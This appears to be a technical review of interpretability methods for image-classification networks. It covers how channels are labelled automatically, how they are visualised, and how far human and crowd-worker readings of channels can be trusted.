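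When Nguyen and colleagues used each class name to tag only one channel in a VGG-16, one channel received the tags goldfinch, toucan and European fire salamander. They infer that it responds to black and yellow patterns. Another channel received table lamp, yurt and lampshade, which suggests that it responds to a trapezoid. Neither "black and yellow" nor "trapezoid" is among the tags, so a person has to work out what the classes have in common. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their tags don't describe parts such as ears, wings or legs. The averages also cover whole images, so a channel that responds to water could be tagged with the names of several ships.

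To see whether the tags help to explain single predictions, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the channels that new images activated most and counted how often the correct class was among the most frequent tags. When every class tagged a quarter of the channels, the correct class was among the top 50 tags for 80% of the images. But with 1,000 classes, this gives each channel 250 tags on average, and they found that the tags became harder to interpret as their number grew.

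### Masks and words from other models

A segmentation model that accepts free text can do the annotators' work. La Rosa and Gilpin let the user write any list of concepts, and such a model marks them in the images. The search for logical formulas then runs on these masks. They could therefore label the bird network using bird photographs, for which there were no suitable annotations. One hundred people rated how many of the concepts in each label were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The labels from ADE20K averaged 1.51, and those from the bird photographs averaged 4.30.

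The segmentation model introduces new errors, and sometimes marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. For the strongest activations in a scene network, labels based on the model's masks shared only 56% of their concepts with labels based on human annotations. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same kind of device. The average IoU was slightly higher with the model's masks (0.079, compared with 0.070), but each score measures agreement with a different set of masks, so the scores don't show which labels are more accurate.

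CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, needs no masks. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that can score how well any text fits any image. According to *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), a program calculates CLIP's score for each concept on every image in a collection and records how strongly each channel responds to the same images. It then labels each channel with the concept whose scores follow the channel's activations most closely. If a channel is strongly active for a car, a bicycle and a cart but inactive for a meadow, the scores for "wheel" would probably show the same pattern.

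The list can now be very long, for instance the 20,000 most common English words, and adding a word takes almost no work. But CLIP's scores apply to the whole image. "Wheel", "road" and "transport" may all fit the same pictures, and CLIP-Dissect doesn't check which of them matches the part of the image where the channel is active. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that one concept often matches several channels, and that the channel with the highest score isn't always the one that best shows the concept in a given image. They therefore represent a concept by a weighted combination of activation maps, as Fong and Vedaldi do in Net2Vec.

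MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues (2022), generates descriptions with an image-to-text model instead of choosing them from a list. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) report in *CoSy* that these descriptions are often vague, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing". A free description can name things that nobody thought of in advance, but it can also be so general that it would fit many channels.

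### Concepts taken from the network itself

The methods described so far start with words and look for channels that match them. Other methods group image regions that produce similar activations in the network, and leave naming the groups until later. These groups don't usually correspond to single channels, because each is defined by a pattern of activations across a whole layer.

ACE (2019), an early method for finding concepts without a fixed list, cuts the images of a class into segments and clusters them by the activations they produce. To run an irregular segment through the network, ACE has to pad it with a plain colour and resize it, which can cause the same artefacts as occlusion patches. CRAFT (2023) avoids the padding by using random square crops, but these may cut an object in half.

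HU-MCD is a more recent method, which Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. It works as follows:

1. Take 400 training images of a class and divide them into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation program.
2. Run each segment through the network with the layer masking of Balasubramanian and Feizi, so that the rest of the image needs no fill.
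3. Cluster the resulting activations. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per image.
4. For each cluster, find the few directions in the layer's activations along which its members vary most. Together, these directions define the concept.
5. For a new image, split its activations φ in the last layer before the class scores into one part for each concept and a remainder that belongs to none.

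The logit for a class is a weighted sum of these activations, so it splits in the same way:

w·φ = w·φ₁ + w·φ₂ + … + w·φ_rest

where w is the list of weights for the class, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the parts for the concepts. If the logit for "car" is 8, the segments showing wheels might account for 3, those showing windows for 2, those showing road for 1 and the remainder for 2. The user then knows that the discovered concepts leave a quarter of the logit unexplained. A list of labelled channels doesn't come with such a figure.

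Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether people could see what the groups had in common. Forty-one participants looked at a highlighted region in one image and decided which of five groups of regions it belonged to. They were right in 70% of cases with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, the method on which HU-MCD is based. Participants found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable. One concept for the class "tailed frog" consisted of human hands, which a person listing frog features would probably not include.

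SAM contributes to this success but also introduces a new error. Its developers trained it on masks annotated by people, so it tends to divide images into pieces that people find meaningful. If a network relies on something that crosses the borders of these pieces, such as the contrast between a car's roof and the sky, HU-MCD may never include it as a candidate concept. Neat outlines also make a region easier to recognise, whether or not the network uses the outline.

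In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (2026), Bianchi, Campi and colleagues use the network's own activation maps to choose which parts of an image to crop. They group similar maps, which leaves three to eight per image, and crop a rectangle around the most active area of each. A factorisation then finds directions that recur across the crops. They drop concepts whose example crops are too dissimilar and can merge concepts that nearly coincide.

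In one example, a VGG-16 labelled a picture of a volcano "traffic light". The most important concept showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and it coincided with electricity cables in the picture. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training set may have too few pictures of volcanoes near cities.

In a matching game, 216 people chose between three groups of images. The average score was 95% for the method of Bianchi and colleagues and 69% for CRAFT. Part of the difference probably comes from filtering, since they remove the concepts that people would find hardest to match, though the network may still use the patterns behind those concepts. When they deleted concepts from images in order of importance, the class score changed by a similar amount for both methods, except that deleting their own top concept caused a larger drop. Their concepts are thus much easier to recognise than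 CRAFT's, but there is only slight evidence that they describe the network better.

### Checking labels with generated images

When a label can be any phrase, there may be no annotated images to test it on. Kopf and colleagues generate them. Their procedure, CoSy, gives the label to a text-to-image model, which produces, for example, 50 pictures of wheels. A program then compares the channel's average activation on these pictures with its activation on ordinary photographs, the control images. One score, the AUC, is the share of all pairs of a generated and a control image in which the generated one activates the channel more. It is 1 for a perfect label and about 0.5 for a random one. The other is

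MAD = (mean for generated images − mean for control images) / standard deviation for control images

Kopf and colleagues first tried CoSy on the output units of four networks, where the correct label is the class name. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. They then compared labelling methods on 50 channels from a late layer of each of several networks. These are the averages for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

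| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 4.98 |
| INVERT | 0.96 | 4.62 |

INVERT, which some of the same researchers developed, chooses labels by their AUC on labelled images, so it has an advantage on the first score. MILAN did no better than chance, but the test may underrate it, because a label like "similar patterns" gives a text-to-image model little information about what to generate. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers of a ResNet-18, where channels respond to simpler patterns that are hard to put into words.

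A label can also score highly when it covers only part of what a channel responds to. Suppose a channel responds to wheels and clocks but is labelled "bicycle wheel". Every generated bicycle wheel activates it strongly, so both scores are excellent, although the label leaves out clocks and most wheels. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested scoring methods by deleting half of a correct concept's labels, the type of AUC that CoSy uses fell noticeably for only 53% of the units and MAD for 60%, compared with 94% for IoU. Both scores thus favour labels that are too specific, including those that name only one meaning of a polysemantic channel.

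Oikarinen and colleagues trace most such failures to rare concepts. If a channel is active on very few images, the many images on which it is inactive may dominate a poor score. Generated images show only what the label names, so they can't be used to find what else activates the channel. That requires a varied collection in which a person or a model has checked every image for the concept.

Polysemantic channels are still a problem for newer methods. *LINE* (2026) describes a labelling method for vision models that uses a language model to propose and revise labels. It reports that the search may follow only one of a channel's meanings, and that giving several labels instead of one helps.

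### Checking labels on resampled images

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far a score measured on one sample of images can be from its true value. For an IoU that counts whole images instead of pixels, their result amounts to

error ≤ √[ln(2k/δ) / 2n]

where k is the number of concepts on the list, n is the number of images in which the channel or the concept is active, and δ is the accepted risk that the error is larger for any concept. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and a risk of 5%, an error of at most 0.02 requires about 13,500 such images. With only 100, the guarantee is no better than 0.23, which is more than most of the IoU scores that Network Dissection reports. The formula gives a worst case, and typical errors are smaller. It also shows that a long list is less of a problem than a small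 sample. With 20,000 concepts, the 13,500 images become about 17,000.

To measure how stable a channel's label is, Yan and colleagues resample the images 100 times, with replacement, and label the channel each time. They report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Users can see whether a channel is labelled "wheel" in nearly every run or whether the label varies between "wheel", "clock" and "plate".

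Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect were both used to label channels of a ResNet-50. Network Dissection's labels were more concrete and changed less between samples, possibly because it also uses the location of the concept. CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a fitting concept that Network Dissection had missed, such as "birding", but it also produced labels like "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are hard to connect with anything visible.

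Stability under resampling is limited evidence that a channel's label is right, because all the samples come from one collection. A channel could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 samples of ADE20K and still be labelled "horse" in Pascal. The guarantee that the reported set contains the right label also holds only if that label is on the list of concepts.

### What annotated images still offer

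Anyone who doubts the label "wheel" from Network Dissection can open the annotated images and see what the annotators outlined, whether they included the tyre, and which wheels they missed. With CLIP-Dissect, the meaning of "wheel" depends on the weights of another network, CLIP, which is as hard to inspect as the one under study. If CLIP confuses wheels with roads, CLIP-Dissect's labels can be wrong without anyone being able to tell from the labels alone.

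Fixed annotations also make scores comparable. With the same images, masks and threshold, two networks can be ranked by how well their channels match "wheel", and one network can be compared before and after retraining. If the scores relied on CLIP or a text-to-image model instead, a new version of that model could change the ranking even if the networks stayed the same. Kuroki and Yamasaki's method needs no annotated images, but they still used Broden to measure whether the method found the right regions.

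Channel scores can be compared only within one collection. Channel 239 scored 0.171 for "horse" in Pascal and 0.069 for "pool table" in ADE20K, and neither score is of much use without the name of its collection.

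## How channels are inspected by eye

A person inspecting a channel can label it "shop window" even if no dataset has shop windows outlined. But the inspector has to work from pictures made from the channel's activations, and every method of making them hides or adds something.

### The activation map over the photograph

The simplest way to visualise a channel is to run the network on a photograph, enlarge the channel's activation map to the photograph's size, and overlay it as a transparent layer of colour. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes this for images 128 pixels wide, whose 64-by-64 maps only have to double in size. Maps from deep layers are usually much smaller.

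*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that displays the maps live while a webcam films the user. The last convolutional layer of the network, which is similar to AlexNet, appears as 256 grey images of 13 by 13 values. One channel was active for the users' faces wherever they moved, and also for the faces of a cat and of lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces. The user can test a guess immediately by turning away or changing the light, which a fixed set of photographs doesn't allow.

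Enlarging such a coarse map adds no detail. In this network, a single active value becomes a spot about 35 pixels wide. If a car's wheel is about that size, the picture looks much the same whether the channel responded to the hub or to the whole wheel. Oramas and colleagues warn that enlarged maps make the network seem to use a larger region than it does. They suspect this is one reason earlier inspectors so often saw channels responding to whole, nameable parts of objects.

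### Top-activating images

To find out what a channel responds to in general, an inspector uses a program that runs a collection of images through the network and picks out those on which the channel responds most strongly. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine from the ImageNet validation set, each cropped to the patch that could have affected the activation. By comparing the nine patches, the inspector can see what varies and what stays the same.

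The ranking depends on how the program turns a map into one number. Suppose a channel's 13-by-13 map for one photograph has a single value of 10, at a wheel, and zeros elsewhere, while its map for a photograph of a wire fence has a value of 1 at all 169 positions. The wheel photograph ranks higher if the program uses the highest value (10 against 1), but the fence photograph ranks higher if it uses the average (1 against 0.06). Averages therefore favour textures and large objects.

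Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, raised two further problems: how many images to keep, and how to find what they have in common when only part of each one matters. Oramas and colleagues averaged the top 100 patches for each channel they had selected. For a network trained on cats, this produced recognisable pictures, such as the dark head of a Siamese. Averaging works only if the pattern has roughly the same position and shape in most patches, and it blurs everything else.

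The top nine images also show only what activates a channel most strongly. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responded to flowers printed on a blanket, even though its top nine images were all of dog faces. *Feature Visualization* points out that a collection of images can also supply examples of weaker activations, so one remedy is to show some of those too.

When examples are drawn from a wider range, such as every image above some activation threshold, most may lie only just above it, because very strong activations are rare. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that a small change in the threshold can then change what the channel seems to mean. They demonstrated this instability on an artificial two-dimensional distribution. The problem matters less when only the top nine images are used, because they stay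 the same wherever the threshold below them lies.

### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

A top-activating patch contains everything that happened to be in front of the camera. To separate the part that excited the channel from the rest, Zeiler and Fergus run the network's operations in reverse, a procedure they call a deconvolutional network:

1. Run the network on the image. At every max-pooling step, record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value.
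2. In the layer of interest, set all activations to zero except the one to be explained.
3. Unpool: return each value to its recorded position, and put zeros in the rest of the neighbourhood.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters in transposed form, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the window it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights.
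6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

For example, if a 2-by-2 neighbourhood held the values 1, 4, 3 and 2, with the 4 at the top right, a value of 5 coming back from the layer above goes to the top right and the other three positions get zero.

Projections can change how an inspector interprets a channel. Nine patches for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but their projections showed grass in the background of each. Without the projections, an inspector would probably have looked for a common feature among the objects in the foreground. Zeiler and Fergus also checked projections by sliding a grey square over the image. The channel's activity dropped strongly when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. They report this check for only three test images, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of how convincing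 the projection looks.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that the projection is almost the same as a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the activation. The two calculations differ only at the ReLU. The gradient blocks the returning signal where the value entering the ReLU was negative, while the projection blocks the signal where the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined both rules and called the result guided backpropagation. Three positions are enough to show the difference:

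| Value entering the ReLU | Returning signal | Gradient | Projection | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the projection passes a signal through a position that was inactive for this image. In the third row, both the projection and guided backpropagation discard a pattern that would have reduced the activation, so neither shows what suppresses a channel.

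Springenberg and colleagues needed a new method because their network had no max-pooling layers, and so no recorded positions of maxima. The original projection no longer produced recognisable structure in the network's higher layers, but guided backpropagation did. It also gave cleaner pictures for a network trained with max-pooling.

Sharper pictures aren't necessarily more faithful. Oramas and colleagues cite two 2018 studies which found that, for class scores, the pictures from both methods depended more on the first layer's filters and the edges in the image than on the chosen class. They argue that this is less of a problem when the method only has to locate what activated a channel already selected for other reasons.

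### Grid patterns

Projections often show a fine grid that is not in the photograph. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces such patterns to uneven overlap between filter windows. When a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, each window shares one pixel with the next. In the projection back to pixels, every second pixel therefore receives contributions from two windows, and the pixels in between from only one. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others one. The overlap is uniform when the filter's width is a multiple of the stride.

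Oramas and colleagues remove the grid by using a stride of one in the backward pass. To make the sizes fit, they first enlarge the map by copying the nearest values. For example, if a 3-by-3 filter with a stride of two reduced a 13-by-13 map to 6 by 6, they enlarge the 6-by-6 map to 11 by 11, and the filter then restores it to 13 by 13. This makes the pictures visibly cleaner, especially for lower layers.

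However, the grid is more than a drawing error. Odena and colleagues note that the network's true gradients are uneven in the same way, so some pixels affect the output more than their neighbours for no good reason. Removing the grid makes it easier to see which object excited the channel, but it hides a real property of the network.

### Images made to excite a channel

The inspector can also do without photographs. Erhan and colleagues look for the image x that maximises a unit's activation a(x), on the condition that the image has a fixed overall size:

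maximise a(x), where ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average of ‖x‖ over the training images. Without this limit, the search could raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme. The search starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to increase the activation, takes a small step in that direction, rescales the image and repeats. Nine random starts mostly led to about the same picture. The networks were small ones for handwritten digits and 12-pixel patches of natural images, and larger networks proved harder.

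In networks trained on photographs, the unrestricted search tends to produce fine noise that excites the channel strongly but resembles nothing recognizable. *Feature Visualization* attributes much of this noise to strides and pooling, which create the same grid patterns in the gradient as in the projections. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause: filters for fine edges are much less active on average than filters for coarse ones (5.4 against 90 in one comparison), so later layers may give them larger weights to compensate. A small change in fine detail would then have a large effect.

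Regularisation steers the search away from such images. Yosinski and colleagues alternate between a step that raises the activation and an operation r that makes the image a little more natural:

x ← r(x + η × ∂a/∂x)

where η is the size of the step. They used four such operations: shrinking all pixel values slightly, blurring, setting faint pixels to zero, and setting pixels that contribute little to the activation to zero. After looking at the results of 300 random combinations, they kept four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. The pictures are therefore recognisable partly because people chose the settings for that reason.

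The recipe in *Feature Visualization* relies mainly on random transformations of the image. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. This removes patterns that excite the channel only at one exact position. The program also adjusts the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, with the waves scaled so that fine detail doesn't dominate. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses random transformations from this recipe, and reports that optimisation without them often produces high-frequency artefacts.

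The objective can be the activation at one position or over the whole channel. In the second case, each extra copy of the pattern raises the objective, which helps explain why many of these pictures repeat the same pattern. The repetition doesn't mean that the channel needs several copies to respond.

A synthetic image can separate the cause of an activation from things that accompany it in photographs, but one image usually shows only one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel whose image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the top of a dog's head. Generating several images together, with a penalty for resembling one another, produced some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur was a better description. Photographs that activated the channel supported this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The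 penalty can also introduce unrelated details, so photographs are still needed as a check.

### Newer generators

Older methods, which generate an image that maximises a channel's activation, often produce repetitive patterns that are hard to interpret on more recent networks, according to Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025). *VITAL* instead adjusts the image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as for real reference images. This discourages repetition, since a wheel repeated forty times would produce far too many high values. *VITAL* also weights the activations by their relevance to the channel under study. Without this weighting, an image for a channel that responds to birds' beaks might fill up with grass, because birds often stand on it.

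For a channel inside the network, the reference images are the patches that activate it most, so the method may miss whatever those patches don't show. If they all show dog faces, it probably won't draw the flowers that also activate the channel. Yosinski and colleagues could partly see those flowers in their own, less natural images.

Other methods use an image generator to make the pictures. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a text prompt for Stable Diffusion until the generated picture strongly activates the chosen units. The system in *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) does not need a separate search for each picture. The results look much more like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* (2017) warned that it may be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the generator. If a generator rarely draws a wheel without a car, an inspector could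 mistake a wheel detector for a car detector.

### The crowd-worker protocol

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues gave the fullest early protocol for turning such pictures into labels. They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene.

The researchers first measured which part of an image affects each channel's activation. For each of the images that activated a channel most strongly, a program made about 5,000 copies, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch of random values at a different position, three pixels apart. It recorded how much the channel's activation changed, whereas an ordinary occlusion heatmap records the class score. The program centred the maps on the point of strongest activation and averaged them. In the scene network's last pooling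 layer, the region that affected the activation was about 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels. The researchers used these regions to cut out the relevant part of each image.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the 60 cut-out images that activated a channel most. They did three things:

1. Name what the images had in common, in their own words.
2. Mark the images that did not fit the name.
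3. Assign the name to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes.

The set also included three control images with strongly negative scores, and workers could submit their answers only if they had marked all three as not fitting. A channel's precision was the share of images that fitted its name. The researchers analysed only channels with a precision above 75%, or more than 45 images out of 60. About 60% of the channels in each layer met this threshold.

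In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 15 channels detected buildings and six each detected a different type of lamp. Of the layer's 256 channels, 115 did not detect objects, perhaps because they responded to textures or parts.

The controls catch workers who click at random, and the cut-off removes channels for which nobody found a common theme. Neither penalises a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for 60 images of dogs. Precision also covers only the top 60 images, so a channel that responds to dogs and more weakly to flowers can get a perfect score as a dog detector.

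### A fault found by looking

Inspection has helped to improve a network. When Zeiler and Fergus inspected the first two layers of AlexNet, they found two problems. Most first-layer filters, which can be displayed directly as small colour pictures, responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, and few responded to patterns in between. The second layer's projections showed aliasing, a false pattern that appears when an image is sampled too sparsely. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of four pixels.

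They reduced the filters from 11 to 7 pixels and the stride from four to two. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were inactive, and the aliasing disappeared. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation images improved as well:

| Network | Wrong first guess | Correct class not among first five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

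The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two changes, because the revised network also had full connections between channels in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had divided the channels between two processors. Still, the inspectors had found a specific fault and a plausible cause, and the fault went away when they changed the layer responsible. The inspection may have worked so well because they didn't have to name any objects.

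### The labour for several thousand channels

VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers. At 60 images per channel, an inspector would have to look at 253,440 images, which takes 70 hours at one second each. If the inspector also has to name each channel and mark the exceptions, two minutes per channel is probably more realistic, for a total of 141 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. Having three people name each channel independently would take 422 hours. If the same share passed the cut-off as in the crowd-worker study, about 1,700 channels would still have no usable label. A ResNet-50 has more than 20,000 channels, so inspecting it would take at least five times as long.

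Computing time depends on the kind of picture. One pass through the collection finds the top-activating images for every channel. Görgün and colleagues report two to three minutes per picture for channels inside a network. At that rate, one picture of each channel in VGG-16 would take 141 to 211 hours on similar hardware. Locating the active region with 5,000 occlusions in each of 60 images per channel could take almost 1.3 billion runs of the network, or about 15 days at 1,000 runs per second.

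Inspectors can avoid most of this work by looking at fewer channels. The selection method of Oramas and colleagues kept between 46 and 248 units, including those in fully connected layers, for the four image collections they tested. At two minutes each, 248 units take just over eight hours to inspect. But the method favours channels that help to predict many images of a class, and Oramas and colleagues note that a larger selection works better for rare examples. Someone investigating an unusual mistake may therefore need a channel that the method left out.

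## How far a person's reading of a channel can be trusted

A person who labels a channel "dog" after looking at the images that activate it most strongly can be wrong for several reasons. Someone else might have labelled the same images "fur". Most of the images that activate the channel may look different from the strongest ones. The channel may be polysemantic, responding both to dogs and to something unrelated that the label leaves out. If the person looked at a synthetic image, it may show a pattern that has little to do with how the network processes photographs. Careful inspection can help decide between "dog" and "fur", but it can't show how the channel responds to images the person hasn't seen.

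### Readers disagree

Hadji and Wildes consider subjective interpretation a major limitation of visualization, and note that the people who judge the pictures are usually the ones who developed the method. Freiesleben adds that people are prone to confirmation bias. They expect to find human concepts, and synthetic images are ambiguous enough to seem to show them. If a network relied on a texture that people have no name for, an inspector would probably overlook it.

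In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found synthetic images as explanations of photographs that strongly activated the same channel. The ratings varied greatly between participants and were neutral on average. Four people said their first gut feeling was more reliable, and a few found the images exhausting to interpret.

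People also make mistakes with concepts that leave little room for opinion. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, chose five channels of a ResNet-50 that matched clear concepts such as "lizard". For each of 300 images, nine crowd workers judged whether it showed the concept. About 13% of their answers contradicted ImageNet's labels.

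With a rare concept, such an error rate can produce more false marks than correct ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images show a lizard. One worker would correctly mark 87 of them, but would also mark 1,287 images without a lizard. A majority vote of three workers reduces the false marks to about 460, still almost five for every correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore take the rarity of the concept into account. If they expect a lizard in 1% of the images, the probability that an image shows one is only 6% when two of three workers mark it, and 75% when all three do.

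### Pure at the top, mixed below

Suppose that an inspector has 100,000 photographs, 5,000 of which show dogs, and counts any activation above 4 as a response. One channel responds to these images:

| Activation | Dogs | Flowers | Other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 to 7 | 400 | 940 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The label "dog" fits the channel poorly, even though all of the top ten images show dogs. Dogs appear in only 500 of the 2,000 images that activate the channel, while flowers appear in 1,000. The channel also does not activate on 4,500 of the 5,000 dog images.

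The crowd-worker protocol of Zhou and colleagues, described in the previous section, measured the share of a channel's top 60 images that fitted its name. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared a version of this measure with others that use all the images, not only the top 60. They recorded how 233 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and almost 5,000 units in its fully connected layers, responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They replaced the crowd workers' names with the most common ImageNet class among the top 60 images.

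One of the alternatives comes from signal detection theory:

informedness = hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1

The hit rate is the share of images of a class that activate the channel, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of all other images that don't. Informedness is the sum of these two rates minus 1, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. In the invented example, the channel's hit rate for dogs is 10%. It stays below the threshold for 93,500 of the 95,000 other images, or 98.4%, so its informedness is only 0.08.

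Another common measure compares average activations:

selectivity = (average for the class − average for the rest) / (average for the class + average for the rest)

If a channel's average activation is 1.0 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else, its selectivity is 0.82. The average for dogs would also be 1.0 if one dog in ten produced an activation of 10 and the other nine produced none, so a high selectivity doesn't mean that the channel responds to most dogs.

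Gale and colleagues found that the top-60 measure and the comparison of averages both gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. So did units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had called object detectors based on Network Dissection. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

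That conclusion depends on what counts as an object. More than 100 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a channel that responded to every dog would produce many false alarms if it were treated as a Pomeranian detector. A wheel detector wouldn't match any single class. The measurements are better evidence against the narrower claim that a channel reliably detects a class if all its top images belong to that class.

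A channel may be activated by things that have nothing in common. Freiesleben discusses three synthetic images that Olah and colleagues made for a single channel, changing the starting point and the objective slightly each time. The images seem to show cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Olah and colleagues call the channel polysemantic, but Freiesleben doubts that images which change so much with the settings establish any meaning. An inspector who saw only one of the three might label the channel "cat" without suspecting a problem.

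### Predicting a channel's response

Researchers can test whether people have understood a channel by asking them to predict its activation, because the prediction can be checked. Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

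The ten participants in the first experiment answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% with synthetic images. Without examples, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. With only one strongly activating example, the scores fell to 73% and 64%.

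Photographs had an advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test, since people want to know how channels behave on natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two choices came from opposite ends of the channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The researchers also write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, so people may match colours or textures without being able to say what a channel responds to.

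Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of it with a square patch 90 pixels wide. One copy had the patch where it reduced the activation most, and another had it where it reduced the activation least. After seeing nine example images for the channel, participants chose the copy that still activated it more. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers, and two of them also did the task themselves. The table gives the crowd workers' scores and those of some simple rules:

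| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| No example images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Other kinds of example, including photographs | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less contrast | 63% |

The examples therefore improved the score by six or seven percentage points, and the kind of example made no significant difference. Someone who ignored the channel and always kept the main object visible would have done almost as well. The two researchers scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the low scores. A patch of fixed size and shape can't always cover exactly what activates a channel, so some questions may have been hard even for a person who understood the channel.

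Participants also disagreed with one another. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

The highest kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.40. If people choose both options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so this kappa means that two people chose the same copy in about 70% of cases. Agreement was relatively low among people who had seen synthetic images.

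Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. More than 1,900 crowd workers judged 767 units from nine networks, in the same kind of task that Borowski and colleagues had used. With photographs as examples, the workers were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. With synthetic images, they did worse for every network tested. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and they did worse on the most recent ones. The researchers had reason to hope that units in larger networks would be easier to understand, because these networks can in principle give each feature its own channel.

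The scores also depended on how extreme the test images were. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme images, for instance from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Although such an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection, scores dropped sharply, and they fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images. Units that were easy to predict on the most extreme images were not necessarily easy to predict on less extreme ones.

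In the invented example, an image at the 99th percentile would be in 1,000th place, where flowers outnumber dogs by more than two to one. A real channel may be less mixed, but the experiment shows that what people learn from the strongest images applies poorly even to the far more numerous images just below them. Repeating the experiment for a whole network would also be expensive. The researchers estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

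### When the picture itself misleads

A person can interpret a picture sensibly and still be wrong about the channel if the picture doesn't reflect what the channel does. Hadji and Wildes describe a study of projections that trace an activation back to the pixels. When the researchers replaced a strong response with random noise and projected the noise back, the result looked similar to the original projection. Part of what a person sees in such a projection therefore comes from the projection method and the network's weights, regardless of what the channel responded to.

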